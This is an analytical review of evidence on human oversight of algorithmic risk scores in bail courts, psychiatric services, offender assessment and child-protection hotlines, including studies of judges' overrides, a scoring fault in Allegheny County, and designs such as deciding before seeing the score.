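The judge received these scores in a written report, along with facts that the tool did not use. One sample report describes a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. He scored 4 for a new arrest and 5 for missing court, so the tool recommended release with regular visits to pretrial services. But the pretrial officer advised the judge to be stricter, saying that the defendant posed a threat to others, showed signs of a mental illness that might make him dangerous, and was already on release for similar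 charges. A judge who followed the officer would be overriding the tool for reasons that at least sound relevant.

The judges overrode 18% of the tool's recommendations. From the published percentages, their decisions in a typical 1,000 cases were roughly as follows.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 739 | 101 | 840 |
| Detain | 86 | 74 | 160 |
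| Total | 825 | 175 | 1,000 |

Judges detained about as many people as they would have by following the tool, but following it would have meant releasing more than half of the people they detained. Most of their overrides therefore amounted to swaps of the kind described earlier.

On average, the misconduct rate among people these judges released was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than it would have been if the tool had released the same number. Angelova and colleagues estimate that this amounts to about 300 extra cases of misconduct a year.

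### How much to trust the estimate

Angelova and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges to estimate what the misconduct rate would be if the tool decided whom to release. They took the defendants whose scores fell below a given threshold and compared judges who had released different shares of them. Suppose one judge released 85% of this group, and 13.0% of those released misbehaved, while another released 95%, and 13.6% misbehaved. A straight line through these two points reaches 13.9% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimate for a tool that released the whole group. The researchers repeated this for a range of thresholds, then compared each judge's misconduct rate with the tool's at the same release rate.

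The line is most trustworthy for defendants with low scores, because at least one judge usually released all of them, leaving little to guess. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the extreme possibilities for everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. The main estimate of 90% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true share could well be 80% but is very unlikely to be as low as 50%.

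The paper also claims that 69% of judges did worse than chance: a lottery releasing the same number of people would have led to less misconduct. This is much less certain. The standard error is 14 points, so the true figure could plausibly be as low as 41%. The claim also depends on an estimate of the misconduct rate if every defendant had been released, including the riskiest, whom many judges detained. That estimate is 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges actually released.

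These figures imply that the defendants the judges detained were less likely to misbehave than those they released. Of every 1,000 defendants, an estimated 147 would have misbehaved if all had gone free. The judges released about 830, of whom 132 misbehaved, which leaves only 15 among the 170 they detained, or 9%. Given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the true figure for detained defendants could be anywhere from zero to about 20%. Fitting a curved line gives 13.5% instead of 14.7%, which implies that fewer than 2% of detained defendants would have misbehaved. That is hard to believe. The safer conclusion is that most judges did worse than the tool, and that some may have done no better than a lottery.

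Angelova and colleagues estimate that if the court released everyone, about 1,950 more people a year, the misconduct rate among those released would fall. The number of misconduct cases would still rise, by about 15 for every 1,000 defendants, because more people would be free.

The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the tool. This suggests that the judges did not do worse simply because they cared more about some kinds of misconduct, such as violence, than others. About a third of judges had smaller racial disparities than the tool among people who would have behaved equally well. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

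### What set the better judges apart

The data were too noisy to grade judges individually, so Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. They put a judge in the better group if the probability that she did worse than the tool was below 90%. That standard is generous, since a judge with an 80% chance of being worse than the tool would qualify. As a group, though, these judges beat the tool by 1.5 percentage points, while the others did worse than it by 3.5 points. Judges overall did worse than the tool by 2.4 points, so the better group must have decided about a fifth of the cases.

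Their advantage was not just luck. For the 54 judges with enough cases, performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second half (correlation 0.64).

Yet the two groups of judges overrode the tool equally often, at the same levels of risk and for similar defendants. They also did not differ significantly in years of experience, sex, race, party or whether they had a law degree. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the researchers tested eight such characteristics, and one result that strong could easily occur by chance. A court administrator could not have identified the better judges from their overrides without knowing what the defendants did afterwards.

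To find the source of the difference, the researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The two models would have produced almost the same misconduct rate, slightly higher than the tool's. The better judges did better than the model of their own decisions, and the other judges did worse than theirs. So both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way but differed in how they used other information.

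The habits that the model could reproduce explained only 0.7 points of the weaker group's 3.5-point shortfall. Adding other details from the written report, such as whether the defendant had a telephone, raised this to 1.0. The researchers found no consistent pattern in the decisions behind the remaining 2.5 points, as would be expected if these judges were reacting to noise.

Some of the judges' mistakes showed a pattern. The weaker judges were less likely than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, though these facts apparently had little to do with misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people whose report included one of the officer's warnings, both of which predicted misconduct. The paper doesn't give the figures behind these statements.

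These judges were also the ones who became harsher after a stranger's arrest for a serious violent crime. Across all the judges, the release rate fell by about 5 percentage points over the next four shifts and then returned to normal. It fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The harsher decisions did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate.

The better judges relied less on cash bail and more often ordered supervision by pretrial services, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with the victim. Angelova and colleagues take this as a sign that these judges understood defendants' needs better. But if treatment and supervision keep people out of trouble, these judges may have had lower misconduct rates because of what they ordered, not because they picked the right people to release. In that case, their advantage over the tool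 was in reducing risk, which it could not do, rather than in predicting it. Similarly, a psychiatrist who treats patients effectively may seem good at predicting risk because her patients do well.

### What judges say they consider

Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges to rate how much each of 19 factors mattered in deciding whether to set cash bail, and 28 judges replied. The two groups gave similar answers about the facts the tool uses, such as a violent charge or a history of missed hearings.

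Among the facts that the tool leaves out, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and what the defendant could afford, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic facts, especially race. Such an admission is surprising in a survey, and it suggests that at least some judges answered candidly.

The judges' answers also match their decisions reasonably well, which is unusual for people's accounts of their own judgement. But the two groups contain only 28 judges in total, and the differences between them barely reach or narrowly miss statistical significance. The question was also about cash bail, so the answers don't show what the judges were thinking when they released defendants the tool had recommended detaining.

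If the pattern is real, the advice to judges would be to ask what a defendant can pay before setting bail. A judge who sets bail at $5,000 without asking doesn't know whether the defendant will be released or stay in jail. Asking would give her information that the tool lacks. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to consider such facts and giving them regular feedback on the people they release.

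### Why the Dane County commissioner did better

In Dane County, the commissioner's decisions led to fewer unnecessary cash bails than the PSA's recommendations would have. In the mid-Atlantic city, nine out of ten judges did worse than their tool. The results may differ partly because the Dane County study covered only one commissioner. If one judge in ten can do better than a tool, that commissioner may be one of them.

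The outcomes also differed, since the Dane County analysis counted only new arrests and the mid-Atlantic one counted missed hearings as well. This is unlikely to matter much, because the mid-Atlantic result was similar for new arrests alone.

Only the mid-Atlantic study compared the judges and the tool at the same release rate, which probably matters more. The tool in the earlier example would release 800 of 1,000 defendants and detain 200, of whom 80 would have misbehaved if released. A judge might agree with the tool about the 800 but also release half of the other 200, chosen at random.

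| | Released | Misconduct after release | Unnecessary detentions | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's own threshold | 800 | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Judge | 900 | 160 | 60 | 220 |
| Tool with a higher threshold | 900 | 145 | 45 | 190 |

The judge makes fewer errors than the tool's recommendations would, so a Dane County analysis that treated both kinds of error as equally bad would favour her. But if the tool had also released 900 people, 145 of them would have misbehaved instead of 160, so she does worse than the tool by the mid-Atlantic method. Both results are correct, because she was right that the threshold was too low but could not tell which of the 200 people to release.

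The commissioner in Dane County may have been in this position, since her advantage over the PSA came from leniency. The mid-Atlantic judges released about as many people as their tool recommended, so their results depended almost entirely on whether they chose the right people, not on leniency. The mid-Atlantic method can't settle the question for a single commissioner, because it compares judges who release different shares of similar defendants.

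The tools also differed, since the PSA is a national instrument and the mid-Atlantic city used a local one that it updated several times. The local tool performed nearly as well as a machine-learning model that the researchers trained on the same facts. A judge has less chance of improving on a tool that already makes good use of the record.

A judge also needs information she can use to improve on the risk score. The Dane County commissioner had a police account of each arrest and sometimes heard from lawyers. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from the written report before the hearing began. The defendant appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, and the judge typically asked him nothing. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little.

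## How scores are used in psychiatric services, forensic assessment and child protection

Outside the courtroom, staff use scores more often to decide who gets attention than to decide who loses their liberty. For example, a nurse may use a score to choose which patient to phone, and a hotline worker may use one to choose which family an investigator should visit.

The evidence from psychiatric services is limited. Researchers have counted what staff did after a flag and asked them whether it was useful, but this does not show whether clinicians dismissed the right flags. Studies of offender assessment and child protection come closer to testing this.

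### What VA staff did with suicide flags

The VA launched REACH VET nationally in 2017. Its model ranks patients separately at each of 141 VA facilities, so a patient's place on the list depends partly on who else attends that facility. A coordinator passes each name to the patient's clinician, who is supposed to review the treatment and contact the patient. In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report how often staff completed each step.

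| Share of flagged patients | March 2017 | December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 50.5% | 90.7% |
| Clinician re-evaluated the patient's care | 46.1% | 87.5% |
| Staff tried to contact the patient | 43.2% | 85.5% |
| Staff reached the patient | 32.0% | 60.7% |

The VA regarded missing steps as a problem to fix and, according to *Learning health systems*, arranged extra advice for sites that were not fully implementing the program. That is sensible for outreach, but these figures don't distinguish a clinician who skipped the review because she knew the patient was safe from one who never opened the message. They also don't show in how many reviews the clinician decided the flag was mistaken.

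The program's effect is hard to measure because suicide attempts fall after a flag even if nobody acts on it. A recent attempt makes a patient more likely to be flagged, and patients flagged at their worst tend to improve. McCarthy and colleagues therefore ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015 to find the patients it would have flagged before the program existed. In both periods, they tracked patients who ranked just below the cut-off as well. The table shows how the share of patients with a recorded attempt changed from the six months before the ranking to the six months after it.

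| | Above the cut-off | Just below it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015, no program | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| 2017–2018, with the program | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

Before adjustment, attempts fell by two percentage points more with the program than without it. The paper's main estimate, adjusted for age and sex, is five points. But the groups' average ages differed by no more than about three years and all were around 93% male, so it is unclear why the adjustment made so much difference. The groups' trends before flagging also differed slightly. A modest reduction in attempts seems likely, but its size is uncertain.

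Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, found no effect on deaths. They estimated that the program lowered the risk of suicide by 8% over two years, with a margin of error from 32% lower to 24% higher. Over one year, the estimated risk was 25% higher with the program, and the margin of error again included no effect. They calculated that a study would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year.

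The model flagged only about 2% of the VA patients who died by suicide, so even a perfect intervention for flagged patients could not have reduced the total number of suicides much. Harris and colleagues found that the model did better among veterans involved with the criminal justice system but still missed 82% of the suicides in that group.

### A fortnightly list for teams in Birmingham

In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022) built a model that estimates a patient's chance of a mental health crisis in the next 28 days. A crisis meant that the patient urgently needed a service such as emergency assessment or a hospital bed. The model covered only patients who had already had at least two crises. Clinicians in Birmingham, England, recorded an opinion of each prediction.

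At one threshold, the model flagged 58% of the cases that were followed by a crisis and 15% of those that were not. Only about 4% of all cases were followed by a crisis, so roughly one flag in seven would have been right.

From November 2018 to May 2019, four community teams received a list of their 25 highest-ranked patients every two weeks. The 60 clinicians, mostly nurses, filled in a first form for 935 cases. They rated the patient as low risk in 38% of these but recorded disagreement with the model in 7%.

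These figures look inconsistent because the form offered disagreement only as one of several reasons for taking no action. A nurse who thought a patient was stable because her team was already looking after him could choose "risk already being managed", and clinicians chose that option in about two-thirds of cases. The 7% therefore probably understates how often they thought a patient was safer than his place on the list suggested. In about 12% of cases, they planned to contact someone they would not otherwise have contacted.

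A week later, the clinicians filled in a second form about whether the prediction had helped. They ticked "not useful" on 340 of 856 forms, so the prediction helped in about 60% of cases. Garriga and colleagues report 64%, but that appears to be a share of all the ticks, and clinicians could tick more than one use. The most common use was deciding which patients to prioritise.

One team found the predictions not useful 71% of the time, compared with less than 30% for each of the others, a difference Garriga and colleagues could not explain. The same team also rated the most patients as low risk and disagreed with the model most often. Its members may have had information the model lacked, or they may have been too confident. The main results do not include how many of their "low risk" patients went on to have a crisis, which would help to distinguish these explanations.

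Clinicians also said the predictions had helped them try to prevent a crisis in 19% of cases. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of those crises would have happened anyway.

### When assessors change an offender's risk level

Studies of offender assessment can test overrides more directly, because staff often record both the tool's risk level and their own. In Ontario, Canada, staff score offenders on a version of the LSI-R and may then raise or lower the risk level, which researchers call a professional override. In *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021) studied the records of 40,539 people. Staff overrode the level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of those overrides raised it. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

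*Utilization and Implications of the Static-99 in Practice* (2012) reports a similar result for a tool that predicts sexual reoffending, although clinicians adjusted the rating in only 30 cases. MHS's *Using Professional Judgment and Overrides in Risk/Needs Assessments* also concludes that most overrides raise the risk level and that discretion makes the assessments less accurate. MHS publishes one of these tools, so it has an interest in assessors trusting the scores. But the studies it cites for the upward pattern include academic research, such as Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo's *Predictive Validity of a General Risk/Needs Assessment Inventory on Sexual Offender Recidivism* (2012). Another study it cites found override rates as high as 74% for sexual offenders and 41% for others.

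An upward override improves predictions only if the people moved are much riskier than their level suggests. If 30% of medium-risk offenders reoffend and 50% of high-risk offenders do, moving a group from medium to high helps only if more than 40% of that group will reoffend. If 35% of the group will reoffend, the override makes the predictions worse, even though the assessor has correctly chosen people who are riskier than average for their level.

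Some of these overrides may look wrong only because the supervision or treatment that followed prevented an offence. Closer supervision can also uncover offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, which would make overrides look more accurate than they were.

Some assessors may raise a man's risk level because another sexual offence would be serious, even though they think it unlikely. This might explain why overrides are common for sexual offenders. It can also lead the next official who reads "high risk" to overestimate how likely the man is to reoffend.

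### A computer fault that produced wrong scores

None of these studies shows what staff do when the computer miscalculates a score. A scoring fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to find out. The county's child-protection hotline takes calls about possible abuse or neglect, and a worker decides whether to send an investigator. Closing a call without an investigation can be a serious mistake. Grimon and Mills calculate in *Better Together?* (2025) that most children in California with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated.

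In August 2016 the county began showing hotline workers a score from 1 to 20. It came from two models, one predicting whether the child would go into care and the other whether someone would report the family again. If any child in the family scored 18 or more on the first model, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the call.

Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could look to the model like one with none. Most of the resulting errors were small, and only about 10% of scores were wrong by more than five points. After the county disclosed the fault, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. These are the results for calls that showed a score between 11 and 15:

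| Score on the screen | Calls investigated | Investigated families accepted for services |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | Almost 60% | More than half |
| Correct or too high | About 30% | 15% |

Workers investigated far more of the families whose scores were too low, and investigators more often decided that those families needed help. Workers investigated calls that should have had a mandatory flag at about the same rate, however low the displayed score was.

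Workers may not have noticed that anything was wrong with the scores. A worker who ignored the score and read the file would have produced the same pattern, because the file contained the history that the faulty queries had missed. But workers did not ignore the tool altogether, and they seem to have given the score some weight without letting it replace the file. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found that the investigation rate rose from 65% to 77% for calls that met the standard for a flag and fell from 61% to 49% for the rest.

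The later analysis also found that the fault was more likely to affect some kinds of case than others, so families whose scores were too low may have been at higher risk than other families with the same recalculated score. This weakens any claim about how much the fault itself changed decisions, but it does not change the conclusions that workers used information besides the score and that the extra investigations tended to find families who needed services.

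The evidence is less encouraging for scores that were too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers investigated 66% of all calls with a mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake, which they took as a sign that workers were catching errors. But the mistaken flags may still have raised the investigation rate, and Fogliato and colleagues found signs that they did. A mistaken flag appeared to multiply the odds of an investigation by about 2.4, and investigators seemed less likely to accept these families for services. There were only 41 such calls, and neither result met the researchers' standard for statistical significance.

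So workers probably resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones but still followed some mistaken ones. One reason may be that they needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, which made investigating easier.

Fogliato and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with what the score alone would have produced. Workers using the tool investigated 62% of calls involving Black children and 53% of other calls. If the county had investigated the calls with the highest displayed scores, the figures would have been 66% and 51%. The workers' decisions produced a smaller racial gap, but the comparison does not show whether they chose the right families to investigate.

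An error of this kind is easier to catch than an ordinary wrong prediction. A worker who could see three earlier reports in the file had the facts the model should have used, and she needed no other information to spot the mistake. The Allegheny results are good evidence that people can protect a system against faulty data, but they don't show that people can improve on a correctly calculated score.

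### Caseworkers talking about a score

Data on decisions cannot show what workers thought of the scores. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. The county had randomly chosen which teams would see a score. Those teams looked at it only after reviewing the family's history, reading the new report and reaching a first view. Discussions took about 12 minutes on average.

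Caseworkers focused on very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the share of children at each score who were likely to go into care, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. Teams could have used these percentages to set a threshold for investigating, but Eiermann and colleagues never saw one do so. Without a threshold, caseworkers had no clear way to base a decision on a score of 12.

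Caseworkers accepted the score when it matched their view and looked for reasons it might be wrong when it did not. Some of the reasons were good. The model did not use the new report, so the score could not reflect that a child had just been injured or that a counsellor was already working with the parents. Other reasons rested on mistakes about the tool. For example, caseworkers sometimes attributed a score to the parents' criminal records, which the model did not use.

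This is a poor way to find errors, because no one checks a wrong score that matches the team's view. A team that underestimates a danger and then sees a score that is also too low will become more confident in its mistake.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In both, the team had planned to close the report but changed its mind after seeing a high score (16 and 20). Among the reports with scores, the score was not significantly linked to the decision to investigate. The transcripts come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. The transcripts also don't show what later happened to the children, so the teams may have been right to keep to their decisions.

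Staff in Northampton County responded more strongly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals there, in which supervisors saw a score beside the usual case records. Seeing the score led to more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment.

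This is better evidence that a score can help than anything from the psychiatric programs. But a child in foster care may be the subject of fewer reports simply because the child no longer lives with the family. The study also compared supervisors who had the score with those who did not, so it does not show whether it helped when supervisors departed from the score.

### Whether a ward or a bail court could catch a faulty score

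De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why hotline workers coped with the fault. The workers could still see the original records and hear what the caller said, and they had time to review this information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so workers who have always had the score might do worse. The researchers based these reasons on their analysis and on conversations with county staff, and did not test them.

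Workers' experience also affects their decisions, largely independently of the tool. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of a child-abuse hotline, found that senior workers were far more likely than junior ones to order an investigation, even for cases with similar scores.

In Allegheny County, individual workers took the calls, so team discussion can't have been what protected families. In Douglas County, the team discussed each case before seeing the score, which gave it an independent view but may also have made members reluctant to change their minds.

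Some bail courts could catch the same kind of fault. In Dane County, a commissioner who knew that a defendant had missed two hearings could notice if the printout showed no missed hearings. Kentucky's judges heard the risk level but not the points, so they could compare the level with what they knew about the defendant but could not check the total.

A psychiatrist usually has better information than any of these judges, because she can talk to the patient and read his notes. If the model flags a patient by mistake, she has a fair chance of noticing. But Allegheny's workers did best when scores were too low, and they had to make a decision on every call, whatever the score. By contrast, REACH VET sends clinicians only the names at the top of the ranking, and the Birmingham teams saw only 25 patients at a time. If a similar fault erased a veteran's past suicide attempts from the model's data,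 he could drop off the list, and his psychiatrist would not see the incorrect score.

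## Ways of organising oversight, and the evidence for them

Governments usually respond to doubts about a risk score by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents that do this. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by computer, fourteen emphasise that users keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely. Green argues that governments should stop treating such oversight as a safeguard.

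### Green's argument and his alternative

Green starts from evidence that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so their overrides tend to make decisions worse. He thinks this is partly because of the job they are given. An agency adopts a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

He argues that requiring oversight does harm if the oversight does not work, because it makes weak tools look safe enough to adopt. In his view, a court that considers a tool too inaccurate to use without a judge should improve the tool or drop it. He would still have reservations about perfect oversight, because it would make it harder to object to tools that are unjust for other reasons.

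His evidence about overrides is weaker for judges than for the public. The participants in some experiments he cites, including Green and Chen's and Grgić-Hlača's, were not judges. He points out that judges often override recommendations to release people, which raises detention rates, and that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. The racial difference is troubling however accurate the judges are, but the frequent overrides may only mean that judges prefer a lower threshold for detention.

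Some overseers do improve accuracy. About one in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did better than the tool, and Allegheny County's hotline workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low. It is therefore too strong to say that people cannot oversee algorithms, but an agency cannot assume that its own staff can. Green's proposal depends only on this second, weaker claim.

He would make an agency publish a written justification before using a tool, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He would ban some uses. For the rest, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, the agency could rely mainly on the tool. If the reverse is true, people should decide alone. In mixed cases people would decide by default, and the agency could add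 the tool only if research showed that it improved their decisions. Developers would test this in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring the tool after adopting it.

This requires evidence for the tool but none for the unaided judge. Dane County's trial results could not have met Green's standard, and the county would have lost little by dropping the PSA. But if New York's judges made as many avoidable mistakes as the simulations suggest, a long approval process for a good tool would leave people needlessly detained. Laboratory tests may also mislead. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* models a judge's response to a score as depending partly on the experiment's design, so she might respond differently once the tool is in routine use.

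### Deciding before seeing the score

If a judge writes down her own estimate before she sees the risk score, the score cannot be her starting point, and the record shows how much it changed her estimate. Green and Chen tested this approach in their second set of experiments, in which 1,156 members of the public predicted how defendants would behave before trial. It produced the most accurate predictions of the five ways of presenting the score.

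*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test with 19 veterinary radiologists, in which the gain was marginal. The radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven saw an AI system's opinion immediately, and eight recorded their own diagnoses first.

| | AI shown immediately | Own diagnosis first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
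| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

The last two rows cover only findings on which experts usually agree. The differences in them could easily be due to chance, but they illustrate the trade-off. Deciding first lost two points when the AI was right and gained four when it was wrong, so it would help overall only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time. This AI was wrong 6% of the time, but a tool like COMPAS, which is wrong about 35% of the time, would be close to that threshold.

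Deciding first took no extra time, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image. But the radiologists who decided first usually kept their answers, revising only 5% of the diagnoses that the AI disagreed with. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) reports a similar habit among clinicians choosing treatments, who tended to criticise the AI's advice without changing their own assessment.

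The closest example in public services is Douglas County, where caseworkers made an initial judgement before seeing the score and rarely changed that judgement afterwards. None of these studies tested the method on judges or psychiatrists.

### Forcing people to think

Deciding first is one of several designs that psychologists call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt a quick judgement so that the person has to reason. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three of them. One required an answer before showing the AI's suggestion, one showed the suggestion only if participants clicked a button, and one made them wait 30 seconds for it. The 199 participants, recruited online, had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a picture of a meal. The simulated AI was right for three meals in four.

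| Correct answers | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs prevented some of the errors caused by wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. The designs did not significantly improve overall performance compared with plain explanations. The figures imply that when the advice was right, participants were correct on about 67% of meals with a forcing design and 72% without one, so they also rejected more good advice. Copying the AI every time would have scored 75% overall.

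Participants found the forcing designs more complex. The designs may also give the most help to people who already enjoy effortful thinking, who need it least. When the AI was wrong, the designs helped everyone to identify the ingredient, but only these people became significantly better at the full task, which included choosing a replacement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), on AI-assisted writing, notes that too much interruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. In a bail court, a 30-second wait in each hearing would add 20 minutes to a list of 40.

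A less directive approach is to give clinicians options instead of a single recommendation. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested this on treatment plans for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the AI listed good options, the share of clinicians choosing one rose from 30% to 57%, and when it listed poor options, the share choosing one of those rose from 2% to 18%. The two increases did not differ significantly, so clinicians seem to have been swayed without checking the quality of the options. Descriptive flags removed the effect of a biased algorithm in the experiment on calling the police, but they may not be as safe elsewhere.

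### Using the score, or the human, only in some cases

A court could show judges a score only in the kinds of case where it has been found to help. The Dane County researchers derived a rule for this, but its estimated gain was tiny, and no court has tested it in new cases. Judges would also see scores for some defendants but not others. A judge who knew the rule might take a missing score as a sign of low risk, as the Vanderbilt clinicians may have done when no alert appeared.

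Another option is to let the tool settle the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a person. Suppose a judge has 1,000 hearings a month and five minutes for each. If she heard only the 200 cases closest to the threshold, she could spend 25 minutes on each. These are also the cases where a little information the tool lacks is most likely to change which decision is right.

However, a case can look clear because the data are wrong. If a fault deleted a man's record, as in Allegheny County, the tool would classify him as clearly low risk and no one would look at his file. A case with any score can also involve a "broken leg", an important fact that the tool does not include. A court would therefore need people to check a random sample of the clear cases. Defendants whose cases went to the judge might also spend more time in jail waiting for a longer hearing.

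The closest evidence from courts is Rambachan's simulation with New York data, in which an algorithm improved results when it replaced only the decisions where judges made systematic mistakes. This supports dividing cases between judges and the algorithm according to where judges make such mistakes, which may not be where the model is uncertain.

### Written reasons for overrides

Some agencies require staff to justify an override in writing and get a supervisor's approval. This should discourage careless overrides, and it creates a record that researchers can study, but it also makes agreeing with the score easier than overriding it. In *SimClinician* (2025), a simulated system for diagnosing mental illness, the clinician can confirm the AI's recommendation with one click but has to complete a short extra step to override it. The designers wanted to discourage impulsive changes, but the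 extra step might also lead a busy psychiatrist to drop a well-founded objection.

Green and Chen tested a related design that filled in the score as each participant's starting answer, which the participant could change. People did better with this design than with no score. They did not have to write reasons for changing the answer, so the experiment tested the effect of a default but not the effect of having to explain an override. Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

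A rule can require judges to give reasons without favouring agreement with the score. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate COMPAS on the record whether or not they followed it. This would take more time, and judges with five-minute hearings might write the same stock sentence in every file. Requiring reasons in a random tenth of all cases, including those where the judge agrees with the score, would take less time and might produce better reasons.

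### Training and the loss of skill

Green cites research in which automation bias persisted even after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output. In one version of their experiment, Green and Chen told participants the actual outcome after each prediction. This was the only version in which participants were not reliably more accurate than people without a score. Volunteers in Lin's study did learn from such feedback, but mainly how rare violent arrests were.

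Using a tool may also weaken people's ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% in colonoscopies done without the software. This is a fall of 6 points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some or all of the fall.

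Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
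| Experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the results were adjusted for differences between patients, the inexperienced group did about as well after the software was removed as before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill in Poland may be temporary, because the doctors there were still using AI in some colonoscopies when their unaided skill was measured. But Pedersen's study was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced group, the margin of error allows a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

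Spotting a polyp is different from judging whether a patient will attempt suicide, and neither study involved psychiatrists or judges. But a psychiatrist who stopped asking unflagged patients about suicide plans could plausibly get worse at it. A clinic could withhold the score in a random share of cases. This would keep her in practice and show how well she does without it, but those patients would lose whatever benefit the score provides.

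### Judging overseers by their results

Judges differ in skill, so a court could give more freedom to override risk scores to judges whose past overrides improved decisions. There is evidence that the better judges are systematically better at picking out relevant information, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call it only suggestive because it comes from 62 judges. None of these studies tested a system that allocated discretion this way.

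Limiting judges' overrides according to their records would be hard to do fairly. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic study decided about 610 cases in three and a half years and released about 500 people, of whom 16% misbehaved. With so few cases, chance alone can move a judge's misconduct rate by about three percentage points either way, which is more than the 2.4-point average gap between the judges and the tool. A court would therefore restrict some good judges and trust some bad ones. Defendants might also object that their chance of a successful override depended on which judge they were assigned.

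Auditing overrides across a whole court requires less certainty about each judge. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges who often followed recommendations to release defendants with judges who seldom did. Fifteen per cent of judges followed them less than 40% of the time, and 22% more than 70% of the time. The judges who followed them most released over three times as many defendants as those who followed them least, but the defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

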